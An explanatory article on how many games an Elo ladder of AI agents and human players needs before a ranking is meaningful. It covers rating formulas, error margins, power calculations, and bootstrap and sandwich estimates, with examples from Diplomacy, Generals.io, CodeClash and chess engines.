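# Ranking AI and Human Players on One Elo Ladder: How Many Games a Standing Needs

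## What does a place on a shared Elo ladder mean?

An Elo rating is a number that represents a player's strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, an American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for chess around 1960, and online games, tennis, football and tests of AI models now use versions of it. A mixed ladder is a rating list that contains both AI agents and human players, and a participant's standing is its rank by rating. Whether an agent's first place on such a list proves that it plays better than the best humans depends a good deal on how many games the ratings are based on.

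*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) reported a tournament of no-press Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest in which the players may not talk. An AI agent came first with a rating of 181 after 50 games, and a human came second with 162 after 13 games. Does the 19-point lead show that the agent is the stronger player, or could it be luck?

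### What a rating gap predicts

If player A's rating is D points above player B's, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where the expected score is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. For a gap of 100 points, −D/400 is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.640.

| Rating gap D | Expected score of the higher-rated player | Points each side expects from 100 games |
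|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50 to 50 |
| 20 | 0.529 | 53 to 47 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 57 to 43 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 64 to 36 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 76 to 24 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 91 to 9 |

The 400 in the formula only sets the unit, so that a lead of 400 points equals odds of ten to one. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), still uses a table based on the bell curve Elo first used. It matches the values above to two decimals, except at 400 points, where it has 0.92. Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same expected score. Over 100 games, 64 wins and 36 losses average 0.64 points per game, and so do 28 wins and 72 draws.

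A gap of 19 rating points is a small edge in both two-player games and Diplomacy. In a two-player game, it gives the favourite an expected score of 0.527 per game, or 6.9 points over thirteen games, compared with 6.5 for an exact equal. That advantage is about a third of the point gained by turning one loss into a win. Diplomacy has seven players, so Bakhtin and colleagues used a generalised version of the formula, in which each player's expected share of the score is proportional to 10^(rating/400), with a correction for the starting country. Under that formula, a 19-point lead means that the agent is expected to collect about 1.12 points for every point the human would collect from the same seat.

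### Why only differences have meaning

The formula depends only on D, the difference between the players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention. FIDE calls its own scale "an arbitrary one". The Diplomacy ratings centre on 0, which is why 181 could top the table, while other projects start everybody at 1200 or 1500. Comparing that 181 with a chess club player's 1500 would be a mistake.

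The difference between two players' Elo ratings is meaningful only if games connect them, directly or through a chain of shared opponents. If AI agents played only each other and humans played only each other, adding 500 points to every agent's rating would not contradict any result. In chess, the lists that rate programs above 3500 are based largely on games between programs, so they do not place those programs on FIDE's human scale. A mixed ladder needs games between humans and AI agents, and only those games determine the rating gap between the two groups.

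### The model behind the formula

Elo's formula is one way of writing the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's 1952 formulation. In the model, each player has one fixed, positive strength. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then A beats B with probability a/(a + b). Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by a gives 1/(1 + b/a). If each strength is written as 10^(rating/400), then b/a is 10^(−D/400), which gives the Elo formula.

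The model lets a ladder predict games that nobody has played. Suppose A beats B three times in four, B beats C three times in four, and A and C have never met. The model multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1, so it predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten. This makes it possible to rank thousands of players together even if most of them have never played each other. It is also a strong assumption, because a single strength for each player can't describe a cycle like rock–paper–scissors.

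Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Elo model on eight collections of real results, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and votes on chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. Yet in six of them, Elo or its close relatives predicted the next result better than more flexible systems that allow for cycles. They attribute this to sparse data, because most players have too few games for a complicated model to learn anything reliable about them. A single rating is therefore a useful approximation, but its predictions deserve more trust than small differences in rank.

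### Two ways of obtaining the ratings

The Elo model can be fitted to game results in more than one way. A batch fit uses all the games at once and finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. With these ratings, each player's expected total score over the games played equals their actual total score. With only two players, if one has won three games and lost one, the fitted gap is 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points.

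Fang and colleagues explain that the method can't give a finite rating to a player who has beaten every opponent, because a higher rating always makes those results a little more probable. The usual fix is a prior, an assumption about how ratings are spread before anyone has played. Bakhtin and colleagues assumed a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of about 350 points. FIDE does something similar for newcomers by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800.

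Public ladders generally use online Elo, which adjusts two ratings after each game and then has no further use for the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The K-factor (K) is the most points a rating can move after one game. Suppose K = 20 and an agent rated 1600 plays a human rated 1500. The agent's expected score is 0.64.

- If the agent wins, it gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points. The ratings become 1607.2 and 1492.8.
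- If they draw, the agent loses 20 × (0.64 − 0.5) = 2.8 points. The ratings become 1597.2 and 1502.8.
- If the agent loses, it drops 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points. The ratings become 1587.2 and 1512.8.

When the gap is right, the gains and losses cancel in the long run. FIDE sets K at 40 for a newcomer's first 30 games, at 20 for players who stay below 2400, and at 10 for good once a player has reached 2400. (It adds the changes up over a rating period instead of publishing them after every game.)

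Online Elo is simple and tracks a player's improvement, but it has three drawbacks. First, ratings depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1500 with K = 40 and split two games, the winner of the first game ends at 1497.7 and the winner of the second at 1502.3, while a batch fit would rate them equal. Second, ratings never settle. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) proves that with a constant K they keep fluctuating even if nobody's true strength changes. For small K, the average error is at most of order √K, so cutting K to a quarter halves the bound. Third, older games lose influence. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) estimates that a rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games. At K = 40 that is about ten games, even if the player has played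 hundreds.

The choice of K can change a rating substantially. Straka and colleagues entered an agent on the public ladder of Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player hunts for the other's hidden base, and later recomputed everybody's ratings from a common start of 1500. With K at 10, 20 and 40, the same games gave the agent 2002.5, 2127.5 and 2305.1 points. Its rating rose by about 300 points, but its lead over the best other player stayed between 137 and 156. This is a reason to read the gaps between ratings and ignore their levels. Still, with the same results, the lead shifted by 19 points between K = 20 and K = 40, as much as the whole gap in the Diplomacy example.

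A batch fit often suits an AI agent better than online Elo does. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, a site that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, switched from online Elo to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. LMSYS noted that online Elo gives recent games more weight because it assumes that strength changes over time, but a model that nobody retrains does not change. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which language models write competing programs, uses a batch fit because online updates depend on game order and step size. Neither method suits every player on a mixed ladder, since the agent may be frozen while its human opponents learn.

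### How AI and humans come to share a scale

Researchers have four ways of getting an agent and people onto one list, and each leaves a different kind of evidence behind.

An agent can take an account on a public ladder and play whoever turns up. The Generals.io agent did so for two months under two accounts, playing 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts that the site's matchmaker found. The main advantage of this method is the large number of games. But the researchers cannot decide which humans play or how often, and some people use several accounts. The site's own rating also depends on a quantity that it does not publish, so Straka and colleagues collected all 173,776 ranked games of the period and recalculated the ratings themselves.

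In an organised tournament, researchers seat agents among recruited humans. Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which seat it held. They earned an hourly wage, so nobody could make more money by colluding. Each of the four agents played 50 games. The 62 people filled the other 1,200 seats, an average of about 19 games each, but one person played 57 games and 18 people played only one or two. No agent ever played against another agent, so the agents can be compared only through their results against humans.

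A frozen pool replaces human players with entries they have already made. Yang and colleagues built ladders of 58 human-written programs for one programming game and 264 for another, ordered by Elo after every program had played every other. A language model writes a program, revises it over seven rounds against the opponent on its current rung, and moves up if it wins most of the rounds, including the last. At best, the 2025 models reached rung 57 of 58 and rung 260 of 264. The opponents don't change or leave the pool, which suits a rating model that assumes fixed strengths. But the language model beats only a program someone once wrote, and that person might have responded with a better one.

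The most direct way to rate an agent is a match against a human who already has a rating. The score is converted to a rating gap, which is added to the human's rating. An agent that takes 64% of the points is rated 100 Elo points above its opponent. The Generals.io agent scored 64% against one of the two highest-rated humans, with 32 wins to 18, although those were ladder games and not an arranged match. Any error in the human's rating carries over to the agent's, and the agent's placement relative to the rest of the pool depends on one person's style of play. FIDE does not rate a match if one of the players is unrated.

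### Three claims of increasing weight

People use ladders to support three claims that are easy to confuse: that a player has roughly a given strength, that the player is stronger than a particular rival, and that the player is stronger than everyone else.

To claim that an agent has roughly a given strength, one needs enough of its games against opponents whose own ratings are reliable. Bakhtin and colleagues made such a claim when they reported that their agent played at least as well as the expert players in that pool. The rating can be rough if it comes with a margin of error, which is why LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the chatbot leaderboard, gives each rating with a 95% interval.

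Showing that the agent is stronger than the human in second place takes more evidence, because both ratings contain chance error and the gap has to be large compared with the two errors combined. The agent's fifty games don't reduce the error in the human's rating, which is based on only thirteen. If the human's rating could easily be 50 points too low, a lead of 19 points is weak evidence, however precisely we know the agent's strength.

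Saying that the agent is stronger than everyone requires its comparisons with all its rivals to be correct at once. The Diplomacy table ranked 43 participants, so the agent had 42 rivals. The agent in the Generals.io recomputation had 14,613. A longer list is more likely to include someone who is much better than a handful of games has shown, and that person may not be in second place. Fang and colleagues say that inferring ranks is harder than inferring ratings, and that having an error margin for each player does not simply solve the problem. Tang and colleagues add that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when a true order exists, depending on who plays whom.

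"Everyone" also includes only the people who played. If the best humans in the world did not play, no number of games among the rest can place the agent above them.

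## How many games does it take to tell two players apart?

The easiest comparison to analyse is a match between two players whose strengths do not change. Luck adds error to the estimated gap between them, and this error shrinks slowly as they play more games. After 100 games without draws, the estimate still has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 35 Elo points, nearly twice the 19-point lead in the Diplomacy tournament.

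### From game results to Elo points

Take a match of n games in which one player's expected score is s and a share d of the games end in draws. Each game gives that player 1, ½ or 0 points. The variance of a single result is the average of its square minus the square of its average. If the player wins with probability w, the average square is w + d/4, because ½ squared is ¼. The average is s = w + d/2, so w equals s − d/2 and the average square equals s − d/4. Subtracting s² leaves

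variance of one game = s(1 − s) − d/4

For equal players who never draw, the variance of one game's score is 0.25. Averaging over n independent games divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the average score. After 100 games, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points.

To turn percentage points into Elo points, one needs the slope of the Elo curve, which is the change in expected score for each extra point of rating. Differentiating the Elo formula gives

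slope = s(1 − s) / 173.7

where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Between equals the slope is 0.00144, so one percentage point of score is worth about 7 Elo points, and five are worth about 35. In general, the standard error of the gap is the standard error of the score divided by the slope:

standard error of the gap = 173.7 × √(s(1 − s) − d/4) / (s(1 − s) × √n)

Without draws, this simplifies to 173.7/√(n·s(1 − s)), which is about 347/√n when the players are nearly equal. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) uses the same derivation, called the delta method, to calculate error margins for the ratings of chess-playing neural networks.

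| Games | Standard error, no draws | 95% margin, no draws | Standard error, half the games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | ±215 | 78 |
| 50 | 49 | ±96 | 35 |
| 100 | 35 | ±68 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 11 | ±22 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±6.8 | 2.5 |

The figures in the table are for players close to each other in strength. If one player wins 64 games out of 100, the estimated gap is 100 points and the standard error is 36, so the 95% interval runs from 29 to 171. The winner is very probably the stronger player, but the match leaves open whether the edge is slight or large. With the same percentage from 50 games, the interval runs from about 0 to 200. (For matches much shorter than that, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is safer than this approximation.)

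Chess programmers have for years used a shortcut to estimate the error in an Elo difference. In the TalkChess forum thread *Estimating ELO difference*, Farina asked how large the error was after 10 games and after 100. The programmer H. G. Muller answered that the 95% margin is roughly 560/√n Elo points after n games. He multiplied a 40% spread per game, typical when about a third of games are drawn, by 7 Elo points per percentage point, and then by 2 for two standard errors. The full formula gives almost the same number.

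### How many games it takes to detect a gap

A margin of error describes a match that has already been played. Someone planning a match wants to know its power, which is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists.

The usual two-sided 5% test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Between equal players, it raises a false alarm in one match out of twenty. Suppose now that the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Chance will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors further out, at 2.80. Setting the gap D equal to 2.80 × 347/√n and solving for n gives

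games needed = (973 / D)²

| True gap | Expected score | Games needed, no draws | Games needed, half drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.640 | 95 | 47 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 380 | 190 |
| 20 | 0.529 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 9,500 | 4,700 |

Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more games.

Halving the rating gap quadruples the number of games needed because the stronger player's expected lead grows faster than the effect of luck. Over 100 games, a player with a 50-point Elo advantage expects to score about 7 points above even, and luck typically shifts the score by 5 points. With a 25-point Elo advantage, the expected lead is less than 4 points, but the effect of luck is still 5. After 400 games, that lead has quadrupled to 14 points while the effect of luck has only doubled to 10, so the ratio between them is the same as for the 50-point advantage after 100 games.

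This is why a match of moderate length rarely separates players of similar strength. If the true gap is 20 Elo points, a 100-game match yields a significant result only about 9% of the time, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the players are equal.

In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with chess openings, to which the same arithmetic applies. In their first set of computer games, the opening move 1.d3 won 40.0% of 870 games, compared with 46.9% for nine other moves. In a test on 270 new games, it won 37.4% against 40.0%, which was not a significant difference. But this second test had about 70% power even if the true deficit was as large as the original one, and only 36% if it was four percentage points. They correctly concluded that the new games neither confirmed the weakness nor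 ruled it out.

The number of games also has to be fixed before the match. Ciarrochi (2006), in *table for detecting significant difference between two engines*, simulated matches between equally strong chess programs, with 32% of games drawn. He found that the leader needs 57% of the points after 100 games, or 52.2% after 1,000, for the lead to be significant at the 5% level. (His thresholds fit a one-sided test. A two-sided test would require about 58% after 100 games.) He warned against watching a match and stopping as soon as the lead reaches significance. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 19%.

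A sequential test is a legitimate way to stop early. *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the one that Stockfish's developers use to test changes to their chess program. The test compares how well two hypotheses, such as "no improvement" and "an improvement of a given size", explain the results so far, and ends when one explains them sufficiently better than the other. Its thresholds allow for the repeated checking.

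All these counts assume a batch fit, because online Elo ratings keep fluctuating however many games are played. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) puts the variance of the error in one online rating at about 1,740 when K is 20, a standard error of 42 points. If the two players' errors are independent, the gap between their ratings has a standard error of 59 points. A head-to-head match of about 35 games would estimate the gap as precisely, so ratings on such a ladder give no better comparison even after a thousand games per player. The paper gives only a probabilistic answer to which player is better: by its formula, a player who leads by 20 points on a K = 20 ladder has about a 63% chance of being the stronger one.

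### What draws change

A draw adds less noise than a win or a loss because its score is in the middle of the scale. If half the games between nearly equal players end in draws, the variance per game drops from 0.25 to 0.125. The standard error falls by a factor of 1.41, so detecting the same Elo gap takes half as many games.

Draws can greatly reduce the margin of error, as a long computer match shows. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports a test of how much the program gains from tables of solved endgames. The version with the tables won 4,084 games, lost 3,298 and drew 18,510, for a gap of 10.55 ± 2.25 points. Its score was 51.5% and its draw rate 71.5%, which gives a margin of 2.26 in the formula. With the same score and no draws, the margin would be 4.23, and the developers would have needed about three and a half times as many games to reach the published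 precision.

Draws reduce the number of games needed to detect a fixed Elo gap, but they also pull the score toward 50% and so shrink the gap. A game with many draws therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to find the better player. Suppose one 100-game match has no draws and ends 64 to 36, while another has 50 draws and the other 50 games split 32 to 18. The leader wins 64% of the decisive games in both matches. The gap is 100 points with a standard error of 36 in the first match, or 2.8 standard errors, and 49 points with a standard error of 25 in the second, or 2.0. The second match is weaker evidence because it has half as many decisive games. To get around this, Stockfish's developers set their test thresholds in "normalized Elo", which measures a lead relative to the spread of single-game results, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate.

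They also need fewer games because they score them in pairs. The two programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, so an opening that favours White helps each program once and much of that luck cancels out. A researcher who arranges a match can do the same, but this is seldom possible on a public ladder, where the site picks the opponents and starting positions.

### Lopsided scores

The simple interval of two standard errors on either side works when scores are between roughly 25% and 75%. Near 0% or 100% the Elo curve is almost flat, so a tiny change in score corresponds to a large change in rating, and precision depends mainly on the number of rare results rather than the total number of games. If a player wins 97 games out of 100, n·s(1 − s) is 2.9, close to the three losses, and the standard error is 102 points. Twelve games between equal players would give about the same precision.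 Muller's rule of thumb gives an even lower figure, counting such a match as about three games.

Some popular formulas leave out the flattening. In the TalkChess discussion, another member, Kai Laskos, gave the 95% margin as 695 × √(4s(1 − s) − d)/√n. This formula uses the slope at 50% for every score, so it is right for even matches but makes the margin about four times too small at a score of 94%.

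The error is also larger on one side of the estimate than on the other. Flick and colleagues played three strength-limited settings of Stockfish against each other, and the highest setting scored 93.8% over 200 games against the middle one. They computed an interval for the score and converted each end into Elo points separately, which gave a gap of 470 points with a range from 401 to 577. That range extends 107 points above the estimate and 69 below it, whereas the simple formula would have given about 82 on each side.

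The formula doesn't work for a perfect score. The middle setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest one, so the estimated gap is infinite, and both the variance and the slope are zero. The result still supports a lower limit on the gap, but no upper limit. A player with a true win rate of 98.2%, or a lead of about 690 points, would win 200 games in a row one time in forty, so smaller gaps are hard to believe.

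One remedy is to add half a win and half a loss to the record before calculating, a correction based on a Jeffreys prior. Two hundred wins out of 200 then give a gap of 1,041 points, and ten out of ten give 529. These gaps are finite, but their size depends partly on the correction. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* used this method and found that it compressed the scale compared with another rating program, rating the strongest networks too low and the weakest too high. For a dominant AI agent, it is therefore safer to report a minimum lead than a single figure.

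### When the two players have not met

The top two players on a ladder may have played each other rarely or never, so their ratings depend on common opponents. Suppose A and B each play n games against opponents of similar strength whose own ratings are very well known. Each player's rating then has a standard error of 347/√n. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add. The gap between A and B therefore has a standard error of 491/√n, and its variance is twice what n direct games would give.

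To bring the variance back down to that of n direct games, each player has to play 2n games, or 4n in total. A 100-point gap that 95 direct games could detect therefore requires 190 games from each player, or 380 in total. A 20-point gap requires about 9,500 games in total instead of 2,400 direct games.

Medical statisticians use the same rule to compare two drugs that were each tested only against a third treatment. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* gives a ratio of 4 when both comparisons have the same number of trials, 4.5 when one has twice as many as the other, and 5.33 when one has three times as many.

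Indirect games are still useful because they usually make up most of the games on a ladder, and a batch fit combines them with the direct ones. If A and B have played 50 games against each other and 100 each against well-measured opponents, the direct and indirect games give equally precise estimates of the gap between them, and combining the two is as precise as having 100 direct games.

An indirect comparison depends on the Elo model being right. In the Stockfish experiment, the highest setting beat the middle one by about 470 points, and the middle one beat the lowest by at least about 690, which together put the highest setting at least 1,160 points above the lowest. When those two played 400 games against each other, the highest setting scored 93.9%, a gap of only 474 points. More games against the middle setting would have made the indirect estimate more precise without correcting it.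 Flick and colleagues could not identify the reason for the discrepancy, but noted that the highest setting's 18 losses came in long games, where Stockfish's method of weakening itself, by choosing some moves at random, may matter more.

### Networks of games

Real ladders connect players through many opponents at once. Statisticians represent these connections as a network called the comparison graph, where each player is a point and a line joins each pair that has played. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove how the shape of this network determines the error in an estimated rating gap in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*.

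Their result treats the network of games as an electrical circuit. Each line becomes a wire whose conductance is the number of games between the two players times s(1 − s), so more games and closer contests raise the conductance. The effective resistance between players A and B is the resistance of the whole network measured between them. In a large and sufficiently well-connected network, the standard error of the gap is the square root of this resistance, and multiplying by 173.7 converts it to Elo points. For two players with only direct games, the resistance is 1/(n·s(1 − s)), which gives the same formula as for a match. Two identical wires in series have twice the resistance of one, which is why the variance doubles for players compared through a shared opponent. Extra chains of opponents act as parallel wires, which lower the resistance and make the comparison more precise.

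A player's own game count is a good guide when the pool is well connected and no pair meets more than once. Han and colleagues show that the resistance between two players is then close to 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the numbers of games each has played, and the rest of the network hardly matters. They caution that the bell-curve approximation can fail when games are spread very unevenly, even in a network with many connections.

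The gap between two players is hard to measure when the network consists of two dense groups with few games between them, which can easily happen with AI agents and humans. Suppose 20 agents have played thousands of games among themselves, 20 humans have done the same, and only ten games have been played between an agent and a human. Any estimate of the gap between an agent and a human depends on those ten games, so its standard error is at least 347/√10, or 110 points, no matter how many more games are played within each group. That minimum applies if the agents and humans are evenly matched. If the agents are strong enough to expect 90% of the points, it rises to 183.

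Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the error in players' estimated strengths depends on who plays whom when the total number of games is fixed. When everyone plays everyone, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of players. In a "barbell", where everybody plays everybody within each of two groups and a single pair links the groups, the worst-case error grows at least with the cube if games are spread evenly over the pairs. A star, in which everyone plays only one central opponent, does as well as the full round robin up to a constant factor. An agent that plays every human on a ladder can therefore help to rank the humans too, provided that it doesn't beat them so heavily that the results carry little information.

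When studies of AI agents report large numbers of games, the games are often played within one group of programs. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) evaluated agents for a card game over 1.33 million games against each other, simple scripted players and two language models. Simulated games are easy to run in large numbers, and that many can reveal small differences in strength between the programs. But they can't show how the programs rank against humans, which the much smaller Diplomacy tournament could do.

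Ratings from two groups of players can't be compared if the groups never play each other. In *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, the chess network AlphaGateau reached 2105 on a scale based on games among the project's own networks. On the public site Lichess, after 100 to 200 games at each of three speeds against other programs and some people, its ratings were 1991, 1829 and 1884. These lower ratings don't mean that 2105 was too high, because nothing tied the two scales together.

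Games between humans and agents may not be enough either. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that finite ratings exist only if, however the players are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If agents have won every game against humans, the gap is finite only because of a prior, which also determines how large the gap looks.

### A guarantee for a whole pool

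Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give a number of games per pair that is guaranteed to be sufficient for an Elo fit to a whole pool. For m players in a two-player game without draws, each pair has to play more than

0.5 × m² × ln(m²/δ) / ε²

games. Now imagine that a player meets every opponent once, and add up the scores that the fitted ratings predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, this total is within ε of what unlimited data would give, for every player at the same time.

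For ten players, a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05) and a permitted error of half a point in each total (about 0.05 per opponent), the bound is 0.5 × 100 × ln(2,000)/0.25, or about 1,520 games per pair. Across all 45 pairs, that comes to more than 68,000 games.

The working formulas give a much lower figure. A player's total over nine opponents has a variance of at most 9 × 0.25/N after N games against each. About 35 games per pair keep the 95% margin for one player within half a point. Covering all ten players at once means using 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the number to about 71 games per pair, still only about a twentieth of what the guarantee requires.

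Most of the difference, a factor of about eleven, arises because the proof makes no allowance for errors cancelling. It makes the error for each pair so small that a player's total would be acceptable even if all the errors pointed the same way. In practice, some opponents have been lucky and others unlucky, so the errors largely cancel. The remaining factor of two arises partly because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on chance errors that holds for any results between 0 and 1 and is looser than the bell curve, and partly because it adds up the failure probabilities of all the pairs as if no two could fail together.

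The cautious bound from Rowland and colleagues doesn't assume that the Elo model is true, so it holds even among players who beat each other in a circle. However, it covers predicted totals, not the order of the players, so two players whose true totals differ by less than the permitted error can still be ranked in the wrong order. It also requires every pair to play, which is not feasible on a large ladder. The 14,614 players in the Generals.io recomputation form about 107 million pairs, but they had played only 173,776 games.

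## How is the error of a rating calculated, and how should it be reported?

The formula 347/√n gives the standard error for a match of n independent games between two nearly equal players. On a ladder, players face different opponents, some play far more than others, and results are often correlated. Three general methods can estimate the standard error from such data: the curvature of the likelihood, the "sandwich" estimator and the bootstrap. Their estimates agree closely when the Elo model fits and the games are independent, but otherwise they can differ by a factor of two or more.

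### The curvature of the likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed results as a function of the ratings, and a batch fit picks the ratings that maximize it. If one player wins 64 of 100 games and loses the rest, the likelihood peaks at a gap of 100 points. At gaps of 29 and 171 points, the ends of the 95% interval, the same results would be six or seven times less probable than at the peak. The sharper the peak, the narrower the range of plausible gaps.

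The curvature of the log-likelihood measures how sharp its peak is. Each game adds s(1 − s) to the curvature, where s is one player's expected score. For 100 games with an expected score of 0.64, the total is 100 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 23.04. The standard error is one divided by the square root of this total, or 0.208. Multiplying by 173.7 converts it to 36 Elo points.

With many players, the curvature becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each player. A game between A and B adds s(1 − s) to the diagonal entries for A and B, and subtracts it from the two entries where one player's row meets the other's column. This matrix has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same number to all the ratings leaves the likelihood unchanged. CodeClash solves this by requiring the ratings of its eight language models to average 1200. Inverting the matrix under such a constraint gives the variance of every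 rating and the covariance of every pair.

This method assumes that the Elo model is right, that the games are independent and that every game ends in a win or a loss. Many ladders enter a draw as half a win and half a loss. That works for the ratings, but the error calculated from the curvature is then too large, because draws make the results less noisy. For 100 games between equals, half of them drawn, the calculated error is 35 points when the true error is 25. If results are clumped rather than independent, the calculated error is too small, which is more dangerous because it makes weak evidence look strong.

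### The sandwich

Sandwich errors replace the noise that the model assumes with the scatter in the actual results:

variance = (1/curvature) × scatter × (1/curvature)

To find the scatter, we subtract the expected score from the actual score in each game, add up the differences within each cluster of related games, then square these totals and sum the squares. If every game in the 64–36 match is its own cluster, there are 64 differences of 0.36 and 36 of −0.64. Their squares sum to 23.04, the same as the curvature, so the standard error is again 36 points.

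Now suppose the match was played in ten sessions of ten games, and the winner scored 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The total is still 64, but the session scores vary far more than they would if the games were independent. The expected score per session is 6.4, and the squared differences from it sum to 104.4. The variance is 104.4/23.04², or 0.197, which makes the standard error 77 points. The 95% interval now runs from −51 to 251, so the match no longer shows which player is better.

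The *RankJudge* (2026) benchmark rates 21 language models on how well they pick out the flawed one of two conversations. It uses sandwich errors because every model judges the same pairs of conversations, and many models can misjudge the same ambiguous pair. The benchmark therefore treats all the results from one pair as a cluster. A game ladder has the same problem if many players play the same map or starting position.

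The method works even if the Elo model is wrong, but it then measures the uncertainty in the best-fitting ratings, which may still predict some pairings badly. LMSYS shows that these ratings match the usual Bradley–Terry strengths when the model holds. The clusters must be independent, and there must be many of them. With only ten, as in the example, sandwich errors tend to be too small.

### The bootstrap

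The bootstrap imitates repeating the competition. From a record of n games, a computer draws n at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some games appear several times and others not at all, and then fits the ratings to this new set. It repeats this process, usually at least a thousand times. The standard deviation of each player's ratings across the repeats estimates the standard error, and cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves a 95% interval. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where people compare chatbots, uses 1,000 bootstrap samples.

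In a simulation by LMSYS, bootstrap and sandwich intervals were often too similar to tell apart by eye. Yang and colleagues tried two versions of the bootstrap, and both agreed well with the errors calculated from the curvature. One version resampled the actual results, while the other, a parametric bootstrap, kept the schedule and simulated new results from the fitted ratings. The parametric version assumes the model is correct, so it can't reveal extra scatter that the model leaves out.

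Resampling the results also fails for a player with a perfect record. If a player has won all seven games, every resample contains only wins, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty in their score is zero. An exact binomial calculation puts the lower limit of the true win rate at 59%, equivalent to a rating lead of just over 60 points. The Wilson interval, an approximation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for win rates near 0 or 100%, puts the lower limit at 65%, or just over 100 points.

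Players with very few games cause another difficulty because they can drop out of a resample altogether. In a tournament of 200 games, a player with one game is missing from 37% of the resamples, and a player with two games is missing from 13%. The 2022 Diplomacy tournament had 18 such players.

### What counts as one observation?

Both the sandwich estimator and the bootstrap require the analyst to decide which results to group together. Games in one session often share an opponent, a mood or an experimental strategy, so their results can be correlated. If any two results in a ten-game session have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the session's total score is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be if the games were independent. A hundred such games carry about as much information as 53 independent ones.

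The dependence can be much stronger, as in CodeClash, where two models play 15 rounds per tournament. Each model carries its program over from one round to the next, so one side often wins nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore count each tournament as one result and resample whole tournaments. They ran 1,680 tournaments, or 25,200 rounds. Treating the rounds as independent would have made the errors look almost four times smaller (√15 ≈ 3.9).

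A seven-player game that ranks everybody can be split into 21 pairwise results (7 × 6/2), so 200 games become 4,200 results. But a player who finishes first beats six opponents at once, perhaps because of a single lucky turn, so these results are less independent than those of 4,200 separate games.

The size of the mistake is easy to work out for evenly matched players. Each player takes part in six of the 21 pairs. If those six results were independent, the number of opponents beaten would have a variance of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. In fact, all seven finishing places are equally likely, so the number beaten is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6, and its variance is 4. The true standard error is therefore √(4/1.5), or 1.63, times the one that the pairwise results suggest. After 50 games against opponents of known strength, the pairwise calculation gives 347/√300 = 20 points, while the real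 error is 33. For each player, a seven-player game is worth 2.25 two-player games, not six. (Bakhtin and colleagues did not split their Diplomacy games into pairs.)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, avoided this problem by resampling whole matches. They entered 12 AI agents in 480 three-player matches, 48 in each of ten board games. To fit the ratings, they split each match into three pairwise results, gave each a weight of one half and counted a tie as half a win. To estimate the errors, they resampled the 48 matches of each game 5,000 times, keeping each match's three players and final ranking together, and recalculated the scores and ratings each time.

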